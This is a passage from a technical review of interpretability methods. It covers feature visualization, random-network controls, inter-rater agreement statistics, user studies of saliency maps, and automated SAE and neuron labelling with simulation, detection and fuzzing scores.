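BERT's neurons may still have some stable meaning. The researchers also tested whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words showed such a trend, against about 2% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce. Such trends are hard to see in the top ten sentences because a sentence usually involves several concepts.

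An SAE feature is supposed to have one clear meaning, but researchers don't know whether that meaning is stable until they check it on other text. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns that validating an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding, and suggests stress-testing the explanation on a different kind of data.

### Images made to order

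Feature visualization synthesises an image instead of choosing one from a collection. This appears to avoid the problem of the collection, but what the viewer sees may now come from the optimiser, the procedure that makes the image. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from Ferenc Huszár. If a neuron responds to pictures of random static, a search for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

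In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes synthetic images the same way as photographs. They used the output units of an image classifier because we know which class each one should respond to. If the synthetic image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do. They measured how similar the activations for synthetic images and photographs were in each layer, on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as two photographs of different classes.

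Through the first two-thirds of the network, the score was close to 0, meaning that the activations for photographs of cats were about as similar to those for a synthetic cat as to those for photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes. The score rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a synthetic image may well have unusual colours or textures. A difference in the middle layers is more concerning because earlier work had described them as responding to parts of objects, which a good image of a cat should share with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

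They add a mathematical argument about what an extreme input can reveal. Suppose that a viewer knows which images give a unit its lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are. The viewer can always guess the midpoint for any new image, and will be wrong by at most

(highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether a new image will fall in the upper or lower half of the range. This is because, for any such unit, another possible unit has the same two extremes but behaves very differently in between.

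This is a worst-case result, and units in real networks may usually be better behaved. It shows that a viewer who generalises from the extreme image is assuming they are. Similar reasoning applies to top-activating examples, which also show only the upper end of a unit's range.

The findings are compatible with Olah and Jermyn's claim that DeepDream images reflect something inside the network, because a synthetic image can do that without showing how the network processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a model but not for confirming a hypothesis, and advise combining it with other methods.

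More recent methods make the images easier to recognise but introduce another source of structure. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the synthetic image until the activations it causes in several layers have a similar distribution to those caused by real photographs, instead of searching for the highest activation. For a neuron inside the network, the photographs are patches that activate it strongly. This discourages the repetitive patterns of older methods. Görgün and colleagues criticise a rival approach that uses an image generator, because it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the generator and which from the network under study. One could ask the same about the reference photographs in their own method. Grass may appear in the result because the photographs contained it. They try to reduce this problem by giving more weight to activations that contribute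 to the chosen neuron.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some were bound to seem responsive by chance.

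*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces this error with a version of BERT whose weights are all random. The experiment used 300 sentences from film reviews and plotted a grid of layers and directions, colouring each cell where the activations correlated with whether the review was positive. At the usual threshold, about one cell in twenty will be coloured by chance. The grid looks like a map of where the model represents sentiment, although the model has learned nothing. The pattern appears because the analyst tested many cells, and a standard statistical correction would remove it.

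A correction for multiple comparisons does not help when the effect is large and real but the model's training did not produce it. To detect such cases, the paper compares a trained model with 100 random versions of it. The measure is the accuracy of a probe trained on the model's activations. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

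so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05. The paper applies this test to three findings of a familiar kind:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random models.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random models, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.
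- **The location of places in Pythia-160m, a small language model.** The embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token before any layer has processed it, already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings. By the last layers, the advantage over the random models was clear.

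With the control, one finding disappeared, another weakened and the third remained. The control did not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. For parts of speech, much of the information is already in the words themselves, and random layers pass it on. Crediting the model with that information is the same mistake as with the saliency maps, where the viewer credits the model with structure that was in the input. The paper lists SAEs among the other methods that have yielded plausible findings in random networks.

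### What a picture has to survive

A picture that only suggests what to test next needs none of these controls, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements. The controls matter once somebody uses the picture to support a claim, and they are a practical way to meet Olah and Jermyn's condition that the structure has no other source.

The right control depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference, and randomising a single block tests whether that block did. Comparing a unit with random directions in the trained model tests whether a pattern belongs to that unit in particular. In BERT, this comparison undermined the claim that patterns belonged to individual neurons. A heatmap should change when the weights change, and a unit's label should still fit when the unit is tested on a different text collection.

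To show that the invented feature 4112 represents cancellations, a researcher could reasonably start with the five lines on its dashboard. The researcher would then check whether the label still fits the top examples from a second collection, such as novels or chat logs. Next, a reader could judge the feature's top examples mixed with those for random directions from the same layer, without knowing which were which. If the reader found equally clear patterns in both, the examples would provide little evidence about this feature in particular.

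The researcher should also write down predictions before looking further. If the label "cancellations" is right, the feature should be active on "the wedding is off", which contains none of the highlighted words, and inactive on "the two errors cancelled out". *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a researcher cannot quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. The paper goes too far in saying that claims such as "this head is an induction head" are not strictly verifiable, since anyone can check whether the head behaves as expected on a new text with repeated random words. But its advice would keep researchers from widening "cancellations" to "disrupted plans" as soon as they find an exception, which is a common temptation.

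An intervention can then test whether the model uses the feature as the label implies. Practical usefulness is a further test, but it also needs controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a benchmark of usefulness can still produce false findings if it has no random baseline or estimate of uncertainty.

Even an explanation that survives all this may have rivals that fit equally well. The paper gives a small example in which an input X is 0 or 1, two parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the output is still correct, so A seems to be the whole mechanism. Switching off A instead makes B look like the whole mechanism. Forcing A to 1 shows that B is not the whole mechanism, because the output is then 1 even when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way. In a large model, nobody knows in advance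 which experiments will distinguish the rival explanations.

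## Do people who inspect the same thing agree, and do they read it correctly?

Comparisons with randomised weights and random directions help show whether a pattern comes from the trained model, but somebody still has to decide what the pattern means. Researchers can have several people judge the same items independently to see whether they agree. Because people can agree and still be wrong, researchers also need to test these interpretations against what the model does. The most thorough tests have used image classifiers.

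### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people look at the dashboards of 100 features and mark each feature as interpretable or not. They agree that 70 are interpretable and 10 are not. They disagree on the other 20, with each rater accepting 10 that the other rejects. Their raw agreement is (70 + 10) / 100 = 0.80.

Much of that agreement could be luck. Each rater called 80 of the 100 features interpretable. If both had handed out their 80 favourable verdicts at random, they would both have said "interpretable" for about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the features and "not" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would therefore have agreed on 68% without looking at a single dashboard. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

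kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The value is low here because the raters often disagreed about which features were bad. Each rejected 20 features, but only 10 of these were the same.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose the raters had both accepted 40 features, both rejected 40, and disagreed on 20, with each rater accepting 10 that the other rejected. Raw agreement would again be 0.80, but chance agreement would be only 0.50, and kappa would rise to 0.60. This makes kappas from different samples hard to compare, so researchers should report raw agreement as well.

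In the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, the judges agreed on 82% of the lists built from random directions, but only because they nearly always saw a pattern. They never both rejected the same list, so kappa could not be above zero for these lists. Across all 87 lists, including the random sentences, the judges agreed 78% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.5.

### Where researchers measured agreement, and where they could not

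In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Their AI agent describes what activates a feature, which output words the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destination names such as Malibu and Kauai.

Two researchers with experience of SAEs judged these descriptions for 40 features, without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers. They rated the plausibility of the stated connection from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as a pass. They also decided whether each feature's inputs and outputs expressed the same concept, expressed different but related concepts, or had no connection supported by the evidence.

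The two researchers agreed on whether the description passed for 37 of the 40 features, with a kappa of 0.826. They agreed on the type of connection for only 28, with a kappa of 0.576, which implies a chance agreement of about 29%. Two people who use three categories in the same proportions would agree by chance at least a third of the time, so these two must have used the categories in different proportions. They probably drew the boundary between two types in different places. Liu and colleagues count construction materials and words such as "mortar" and "limestone" as the same concept, but game mechanics and words such as "balance" and "nerf" as different ones, and someone could reasonably reverse either decision.

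With only 40 features, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2. The sample also deliberately mixed features with low, middling and high scores, and raters agree more easily when the items differ clearly. Most importantly, the researchers were judging finished descriptions. Two people who agree that a description is plausible might still have written different ones from the dashboard alone.

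Some of the best-known ratings of raw features could not have revealed disagreement between raters. Kissane and colleagues, for example, rated their features together. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used a more careful procedure to compare a new kind of SAE with the standard kind. Raters saw features in random order without knowing which SAE each came from, wrote an explanation if they could find one, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable.

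Five raters judged 150 features of one language model, each rating one feature from each of 30 SAEs (5 × 30 = 150). Seven raters judged 192 features of another model, each rating one feature from each of 24 SAEs, except for one who rated twice as many (8 × 24 = 192). The number of ratings equals the number of features, so only one person judged each feature.

This design suited its purpose because comparing the two kinds of SAE within each rater's answers cancels out differences in strictness, and a fixed number of ratings covers more features if no two raters judge the same one. The new SAEs scored 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). But we cannot tell from the ratings whether another panel would have called the same features interpretable. A follow-up comparison of three SAE designs used much the same procedure, with five raters each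 judging one feature from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 ratings. The published results again include no agreement figure.

Averages can hide disagreement even when several people rate the same thing. Crowdworkers rated the interpretability of units in Pythia-70M, another small language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6, random SAE features 52.8, and features from two circuits 62.3 and 81.5. An average near 50 could mean that everyone found the features moderately interpretable or that the raters were sharply divided. The crowdworkers came from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and the researchers who recruited them expected that a random sample of people would have given more varied answers.

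Cleaning the data can also hide disagreement. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people looked at five photographs for each of two features of an image model and tried to name what the feature responded to. One feature responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. The researchers excluded people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very unspecific. This makes sense if those people were not trying, but a vague description can also be an honest response to an unclear feature. Participants needed 25 minutes on average for the two features, so a panel of this size could not cover many more.

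### Do people read heatmaps correctly?

To check whether people read a heatmap correctly, researchers need to know independently what the model relies on. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps. In one of them, researchers trained image classifiers on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written across each picture. For some classifiers the caption always named the object, and for others it was often or always a random word. The researchers then measured how much each classifier depended on the caption by testing it on photographs without captions.

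Fifty crowdworkers looked at saliency maps for two of these classifiers and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One classifier recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but they thought the caption mattered more. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people to predict whether a classifier would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants could study 12 similar photographs, some of which the classifier had got right and some wrong. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. Those who saw the maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for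 the others. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.045) but amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. The maps helped people notice specific details that influenced the classifier, but knowing these details was seldom enough to predict what it would do with a new photograph.

Of the 47 studies in Müller's review that compared saliency maps with no maps, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. These add up to more than 100% because many studies found different effects in different conditions. Müller warns against reading too much into such percentages, since a study counts as finding a benefit whether it found one in every condition or in only one.

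In the review, heatmaps helped people most consistently when they were looking for a bias, such as a classifier's reliance on the background. They did not help people understand why a classifier kept confusing two similar species of fox, presumably because its maps looked almost the same whether its answer was right or wrong. A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but not what the model computes from them. Müller also describes habits that would mislead an interpretability researcher. People tend to infer that the model's answer is correct when a map highlights sensible areas, and some professional AI developers stopped looking for other problems after finding an apparent one in a few examples.

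The way a saliency map is drawn matters too. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether saliency maps matched an object in a photograph. A third saw each map as a mask, which shows only the areas above some threshold, a third saw it as contour lines, and a third saw it as a coloured heatmap. Each map appeared in nine versions with different thresholds or colour ranges, and participants selected every version they thought captured the object.

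When a map overlapped little with the object, the drawing style made hardly any difference. As the overlap grew, people who saw heatmaps or contours accepted more versions than those who saw masks. For one map of a polar bear, one participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another accepted three of the nine masks. The same numbers can therefore look more or less convincing depending on how a researcher displays them. Participants were also more tolerant of maps that spilled over the edges of an object than of maps that covered only part of it. In early trials, Zhao and colleagues had shown one version at a time, but the answers varied widely and depended heavily on the order.

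### Can people predict what activates a unit?

Researchers can check their interpretation of a neuron or other unit against its activations. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) turned this into a test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants reference images that activated a channel of an image classifier very strongly or very weakly. Participants then saw two new photographs, one with high activation and one with low, and chose the one they expected to activate the channel more.

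In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images from feature visualization. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. They were also more confident and almost four seconds faster with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline for the synthetic images. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and lay people.

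These results support visual inspection, because people with no training could learn something true about a channel from a few examples. However, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images when people saw only one reference image, and papers often print just one image per unit. Borowski and colleagues also chose the new photographs from the extremes of each channel's range to give people the best chance, so the 92% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

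In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the same kind of test on 767 units from nine image models, with more than 1,900 online participants. Thirty people judged each unit. With photographs as references, they were right about 80% of the time, with little variation between models. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about a million to 400 million images, but neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to read. Units in two of the newer designs were harder to read than those in GoogLeNet, the oldest model tested. All nine models are tiny by current standards, so the result does not show how readable units are in today's largest models, but it is a reason not to expect units to become clearer as models improve.

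Zimmermann and colleagues then gave people a slightly harder version of the task for two of the models. They kept the same reference images but replaced the most extreme photographs that people chose between with less extreme ones, beginning at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to guessing when they were synthetic images. The units that were easiest to read in the original test were not reliably the easiest in the harder one.

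People who label a unit from its top-activating examples can learn to recognise other extreme cases while remaining unsure about cases that are only a little weaker. The five lines on the dashboard of the invented feature 4112 may therefore be a poor guide to its weaker activations.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) ran a similar test on text. Three people read a label for an SAE feature and two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activated the feature. With labels from the paper's own method, they picked the right text for 43.67 of 50 features on average, compared with 31.67 with labels from a rival method and 25 expected from guessing. This shows that people can apply a good label, but not that they can work one out from a list of examples. The averages also don't show whether all three people failed on the same features, which would point to bad labels, or on different ones, which would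 point to individual mistakes.

A correct choice does not prove that the person has the right label in mind. Someone who thinks feature 4112 represents bad weather would choose a cancelled ferry over a cake recipe, and so would someone who thinks it represents cancelled events. To separate the two labels, a researcher would have to offer a choice between a storm that disrupts nothing and a concert cancelled because the singer is ill. Researchers rarely choose test items this way, because they would have to know the rival labels in advance.

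### Why readers disagree

Two readers may disagree because the question is vague, the unit is ambiguous, one of them is careless, or they have different backgrounds, and these problems need different remedies.

"Is this feature interpretable?" is a vague question, and researchers have interpreted it differently. Kissane and colleagues required a feature's pattern to hold in its weaker examples as well as its strongest. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked whether any explanation fitted the feature's behaviour, above all on its strongest examples. Raters in the follow-up study had to decide whether a feature mostly had a single meaning. A feature that responds strongly to cancelled events and weakly to a jumble of other things could pass one of these tests and fail another. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two people judged the same 40 features on two questions, and disagreed about 3 features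 on one question and 12 on the other. Better definitions, with examples of borderline cases, would probably have narrowed that gap.

No definition will help if the unit itself is ambiguous, like the BERT neuron whose top sentences changed with the text collection. Two people who saw different collections would disagree about its label even though both had described their examples accurately. Their disagreement shows that the neuron is ambiguous, and pressing the raters to agree would hide this. It would be better to record both labels and the texts on which each one holds.

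Participants are careless often enough that researchers who don't check for it could easily mistake inattention for a property of the model. Zimmermann and colleagues recruited only experienced online workers with good records and mixed a few obvious questions into the task. They excluded people who missed these questions, failed the practice round, or worked implausibly fast or slowly. They rejected 57,310 responses, including 10,570 rejected only because the person had taken part before. The other rejections made up about 35% of all responses collected.

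Training may matter more for describing a feature of a language model than for matching photographs, which requires no technical vocabulary and in which experts had no advantage. The raters of Pythia-70M often labelled features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. Linguists might have noticed the grammatical patterns and overlooked the topics.

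Researchers can usually tell these causes apart if several people judge the same features and each person sees some features twice. Someone who contradicts their own earlier verdicts is probably careless or tired. Someone who is consistent but rejects far more features than the others is applying a stricter standard. If the whole panel splits over the same few features, the problem is either the question or the features themselves, and asking a clearer question will show which. This method requires more ratings per feature, but even 30 shared features would reveal a serious problem.

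### Why agreement does not show that a reading is true

Suppose that every feature in the worked case really is either interpretable or not. Whenever the two raters disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. They disagree on 20 features, so at least 20 of their 200 verdicts are wrong, and their average accuracy is at most 90%. If they were also wrong about all 80 features on which they agreed, it would be 10%. Raw agreement of 0.80 is therefore compatible with an average accuracy anywhere from 10% to 90%.

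Correcting for chance does not solve this, because kappa removes the agreement that two people would reach by guessing independently, but not the agreement they reach because the same thing misled them both. A saliency map that copies the edges of a photograph will look right to almost everyone. The raters who overlooked plural nouns could have agreed perfectly on a topic label while all missing the grammatical pattern. The BERT judges' agreement on the lists from random directions was not evidence of a special unit in the model. Adding more raters who have the same background and see the same display would only make the shared mistake look better established.

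Agreement is stronger evidence when the readers have less in common. One person could label feature 4112 from news reports and another from customer service chats, without seeing each other's examples. If both wrote "cancellations", the label probably wouldn't be due to a quirk of either collection. If one wrote "cancelled events" and the other "refund requests", the researcher would know that at least one label depended on the choice of texts. Two people reading the same examples might never have discovered this.

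## How does automated labelling work, and how closely does it match human judgement?

A person labelling a unit reads some examples, describes what they have in common and, if careful, checks the description on new text. In automated labelling, language models do all three jobs. An explainer model writes the label, and a scorer model uses only that label to predict how the unit responds to text the explainer never saw. This check is stricter than most hand labelling, where the person who wrote the label usually also decides whether it fits.

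### From activations to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for labelling SAE features that several later studies have adapted. It has five steps:

1. Run the model over a text collection and record every feature's activations. They used ten million tokens of web text.
2. For each feature, choose examples to show the explainer, here 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature is active.
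3. Give the passages to the explainer, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and ask for a short description.
4. Give the scorer this label and a mixture of new passages, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.
5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

Each step involves a choice that a human labeller would also face. The choice of text collection determines which features can be labelled. In an SAE with about 131,000 features, 15% never activated on the ten million tokens, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. On a collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated.

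The choice of examples affects how broad the label is. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the top-activating examples of one feature, it described the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. Examples from the whole range of activations led to a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy and predicted the feature's behaviour much better. Another feature's top examples were clearly about food and leftovers, but the broad sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that predicted little better than chance. On average, the broad samples produced slightly better labels.

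The explainer's instructions also affect the label. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer to write a concise description and not to list possible interpretations. If it read the five lines on the dashboard of the invented feature 4112, it would therefore have to choose between "cancelled events" and "disruption by bad weather", and readers of the label would not know that it had made a choice.

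### OpenAI's first large run

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the explain-and-score method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, before large SAEs existed, and used GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by using the label to predict its activation on every token of other texts.

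OpenAI's summary of the project reports labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the labels, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Labels that contractors wrote for comparison were better than GPT-4's.

A low score in this project can occur because the label is bad or because the neuron responds to a jumble of things that no short label could cover. The scorer may also have misapplied a good label, since GPT-4 was still worse than people at simulating neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fell sharply for neurons in larger models and improved only slowly with larger explainers. This suggested that the neurons were a large part of the problem, which is one reason later work turned to SAE features.

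Bills and colleagues considered whether GPT-4 might write labels that helped GPT-4 predict activations but meant little to a human reader. To check, they asked people to compare labels, and people preferred the ones with higher scores. This was an early sign that the score tracks human judgement, though a label people prefer may still be false. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found high error rates in even the labels given the most confidence.

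### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Most studies use one of three scores, which set the scorer different tasks. The score that Bills and colleagues used is called simulation. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between the predicted values p and the true values t:

r = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

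where t̄ and p̄ are the averages. Suppose that the text is the headline "Morning ferry cancelled, others delayed today", with each word as one token. Feature 4112 responds strongly to "cancelled" and weakly to "delayed", so its true activations are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2, 0). A scorer with the label "cancelled events" predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0). Both lists have an average of 1.67, and the formula gives

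r = 63.3 / √(51.3 × 83.3) ≈ 0.97

The score is nearly perfect, although the scorer missed one of the two responses. Correlation gives most weight to the largest values, so the score depends almost entirely on "cancelled". If the scorer had put its 10 on "delayed" instead, the correlation would have been only 0.05. Predicting 10 instead of 8 doesn't lower the score either, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale.

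In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the feature, without having to identify where in the passage it activates. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, describes the label as a classifier that can have low precision or low recall. Suppose a feature responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" has high recall because it covers all the activating passages, but low precision because it also covers many others. The label "*stop* after *don't*" has high precision, but its recall is low because it misses the passages with "won't".

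In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages in which some tokens are marked and decides whether the marks are right. For feature 4112, a mark on "cancelled" in the line about the gym membership would be right, and one on "March" would be wrong. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a version in which every passage activates the feature, so the scorer cannot succeed just by recognising the topic.

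Studies report detection and fuzzing scores as either the share of correct answers or the AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures if half the cases are positive.

A label can score well on one task and badly on another. "Bad weather" might get a fair detection score for feature 4112, because many of the passages that activate it mention storms or snow, but in fuzzing a strict scorer would reject a mark on the word "cancelled". Paulo and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. Its fuzzing score was 0.90, because the marked words were such verbs, but its detection score was 0.43, because almost any passage contains one. Another feature, for web addresses, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because it is easier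 for a scorer to accept a marked address than to predict which pieces of it activate the feature.

Fuzzing and simulation ranked 800 labels in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation between detection and simulation was only 0.44. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

### Do models write labels as well as people?

Paulo and colleagues had people write labels for 100 features and ran the same tests on them as on labels from three language models. The figures are medians.

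| Who wrote the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

On fuzzing and detection, the two larger models did as well as people. People still did noticeably better on simulation, where the middle half of their scores ran from 0.32 to 0.39, compared with 0.28 to 0.32 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only simulation also tests how strongly each token activates the feature, so people may have described the patterns more exactly. All three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

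A year and a half after the OpenAI project, automatic labels also scored higher than human ones on simulation. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B for the research organisation Transluce. The automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for labels people wrote for a subset of the neurons.

The method partly explains this result. The researchers had a small commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, write 50 different labels for each of 2,000 neurons, and kept the one with the highest simulation score. They then fine-tuned the model to write labels like these directly, and for the final database they again took the best of 25 attempts. Scores can vary widely between attempts. One neuron responds to fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB". Four of its candidate labels, which mentioned things like technical terms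 and official documentation, scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth listed the fragments and scored 0.86.

Trying many labels and testing each one is sensible, and few people would have the patience for it. But the researchers therefore selected the automatic labels for high simulation scores before comparing them with human labels on the same measure. The human labels apparently went through no such selection. The 0.61 shows that the method is good at producing labels that let a scorer predict strong activations, but it doesn't show that the method writes better descriptions than people do.

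Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model as the scorer, which could predict activations quickly enough to test 25 labels per neuron. They used only top-activating examples to write the labels, but acknowledge that a neuron's weaker activations sometimes matter for the behaviour under study.

### Labels for the whole range, and for effects

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) include weaker activations when writing and scoring labels. They sort documents into bins by how strongly a feature activates on them, with a separate bin for documents in which it is inactive. The explainer sees snippets from all the bins and writes a label of at most 20 words. The scorer then reads 50 documents and predicts which bin each came from. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bins.

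In the headline example, ignoring "delayed" would barely lower the score. The same mistake would lower it more here, because a document that activates the feature weakly counts as much as one that activates it strongly. The researchers were building a classifier to recognise text written by AI and wanted to be able to explain its decisions, so they kept only features whose labels scored above 0.7. On one test with unfamiliar texts, their best classifier did equally well with and without the discarded features.

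All of these labels describe what activates a unit. Paulo and colleagues also tried labelling features by their effects. They strengthened a feature while the model was writing, showed the explainer which next tokens became more likely, and then tested whether its label fitted the text the altered model produced. One feature made the model use words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple description. Features that scored low on fuzzing tended to do slightly better on this test, so some apparently uninterpretable features may only need a label that describes their effects. This method might label feature 4112 "introduces a reason", whereas the ordinary pipeline labels it "cancelled events".

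### Models that read activations directly

In the pipelines described so far, the explainer reads text and sees activations only as numbers beside the words. Some researchers instead train a language model to take activations as input and describe them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tunes models to describe which inputs activate their own features and to predict the effects of changing their activations. A model fine-tuned this way explained itself better than other models explained it, even when those models were larger or more capable. The strongest model available may therefore not be the best explainer for a feature. However, the labels then come from the model under inspection, and somebody who distrusts that model may not want to accept them.

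Activation oracles, introduced in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about activations. A user gives the oracle the activations that a model produced while reading a text, along with a question such as "Is the writer complaining about something?", and gets an answer in words. The user can do this without finding features first, but has to know what to ask. There is also no simple way to check the oracle's answer when nobody knows the true one.

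Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from 2026, have a built-in check. One model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction. This resembles explaining and scoring, but it covers the whole list of activations instead of a single unit. Bills and colleagues' worry about GPT-4 applies here too. Although a good reconstruction shows that the text carries information for the second model, a human reader might take the same words to mean something else.

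Both methods describe the model's state at one point in one text, whereas a label is supposed to describe a unit across all texts. They can be used together, and Neuronpedia has tried feeding a feature's direction into a natural language autoencoder to obtain a label. This is cheaper than sending dozens of examples to an explainer, but it is speculative because the autoencoder was trained on complete activations, not single directions.

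### Do scorers judge as people do?

If a model tests labels in place of a person, its scores should resemble a person's. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted particular passages, on a scale from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". They averaged each label's ratings over at least five passages and compared the averages with the automatic scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Scores like these can separate good batches of labels from bad ones, but they will often be wrong about a single label. Paulo and colleagues do not report how well the raters agreed with each other, which would show how high the correlation could have been.

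*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for SAE features scored with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Three annotators each repeated the whole task for 30 features, reading the activating examples, writing their own label, and predicting which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. The three annotators' predictions, 450 each, matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time, or 97.3% on average.

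A match rate this high can mean very little if nearly all the answers are "no", as they would be if the passages came at random from a large collection. Suppose a person marks 2 passages out of 100 as activating, and the model marks one different passage. They disagree on 3 passages and match on 97%, but never agree that a passage is activating. If each answered "no" about 98.6% of the time, independently of the other, they would match on 97.3% by chance.

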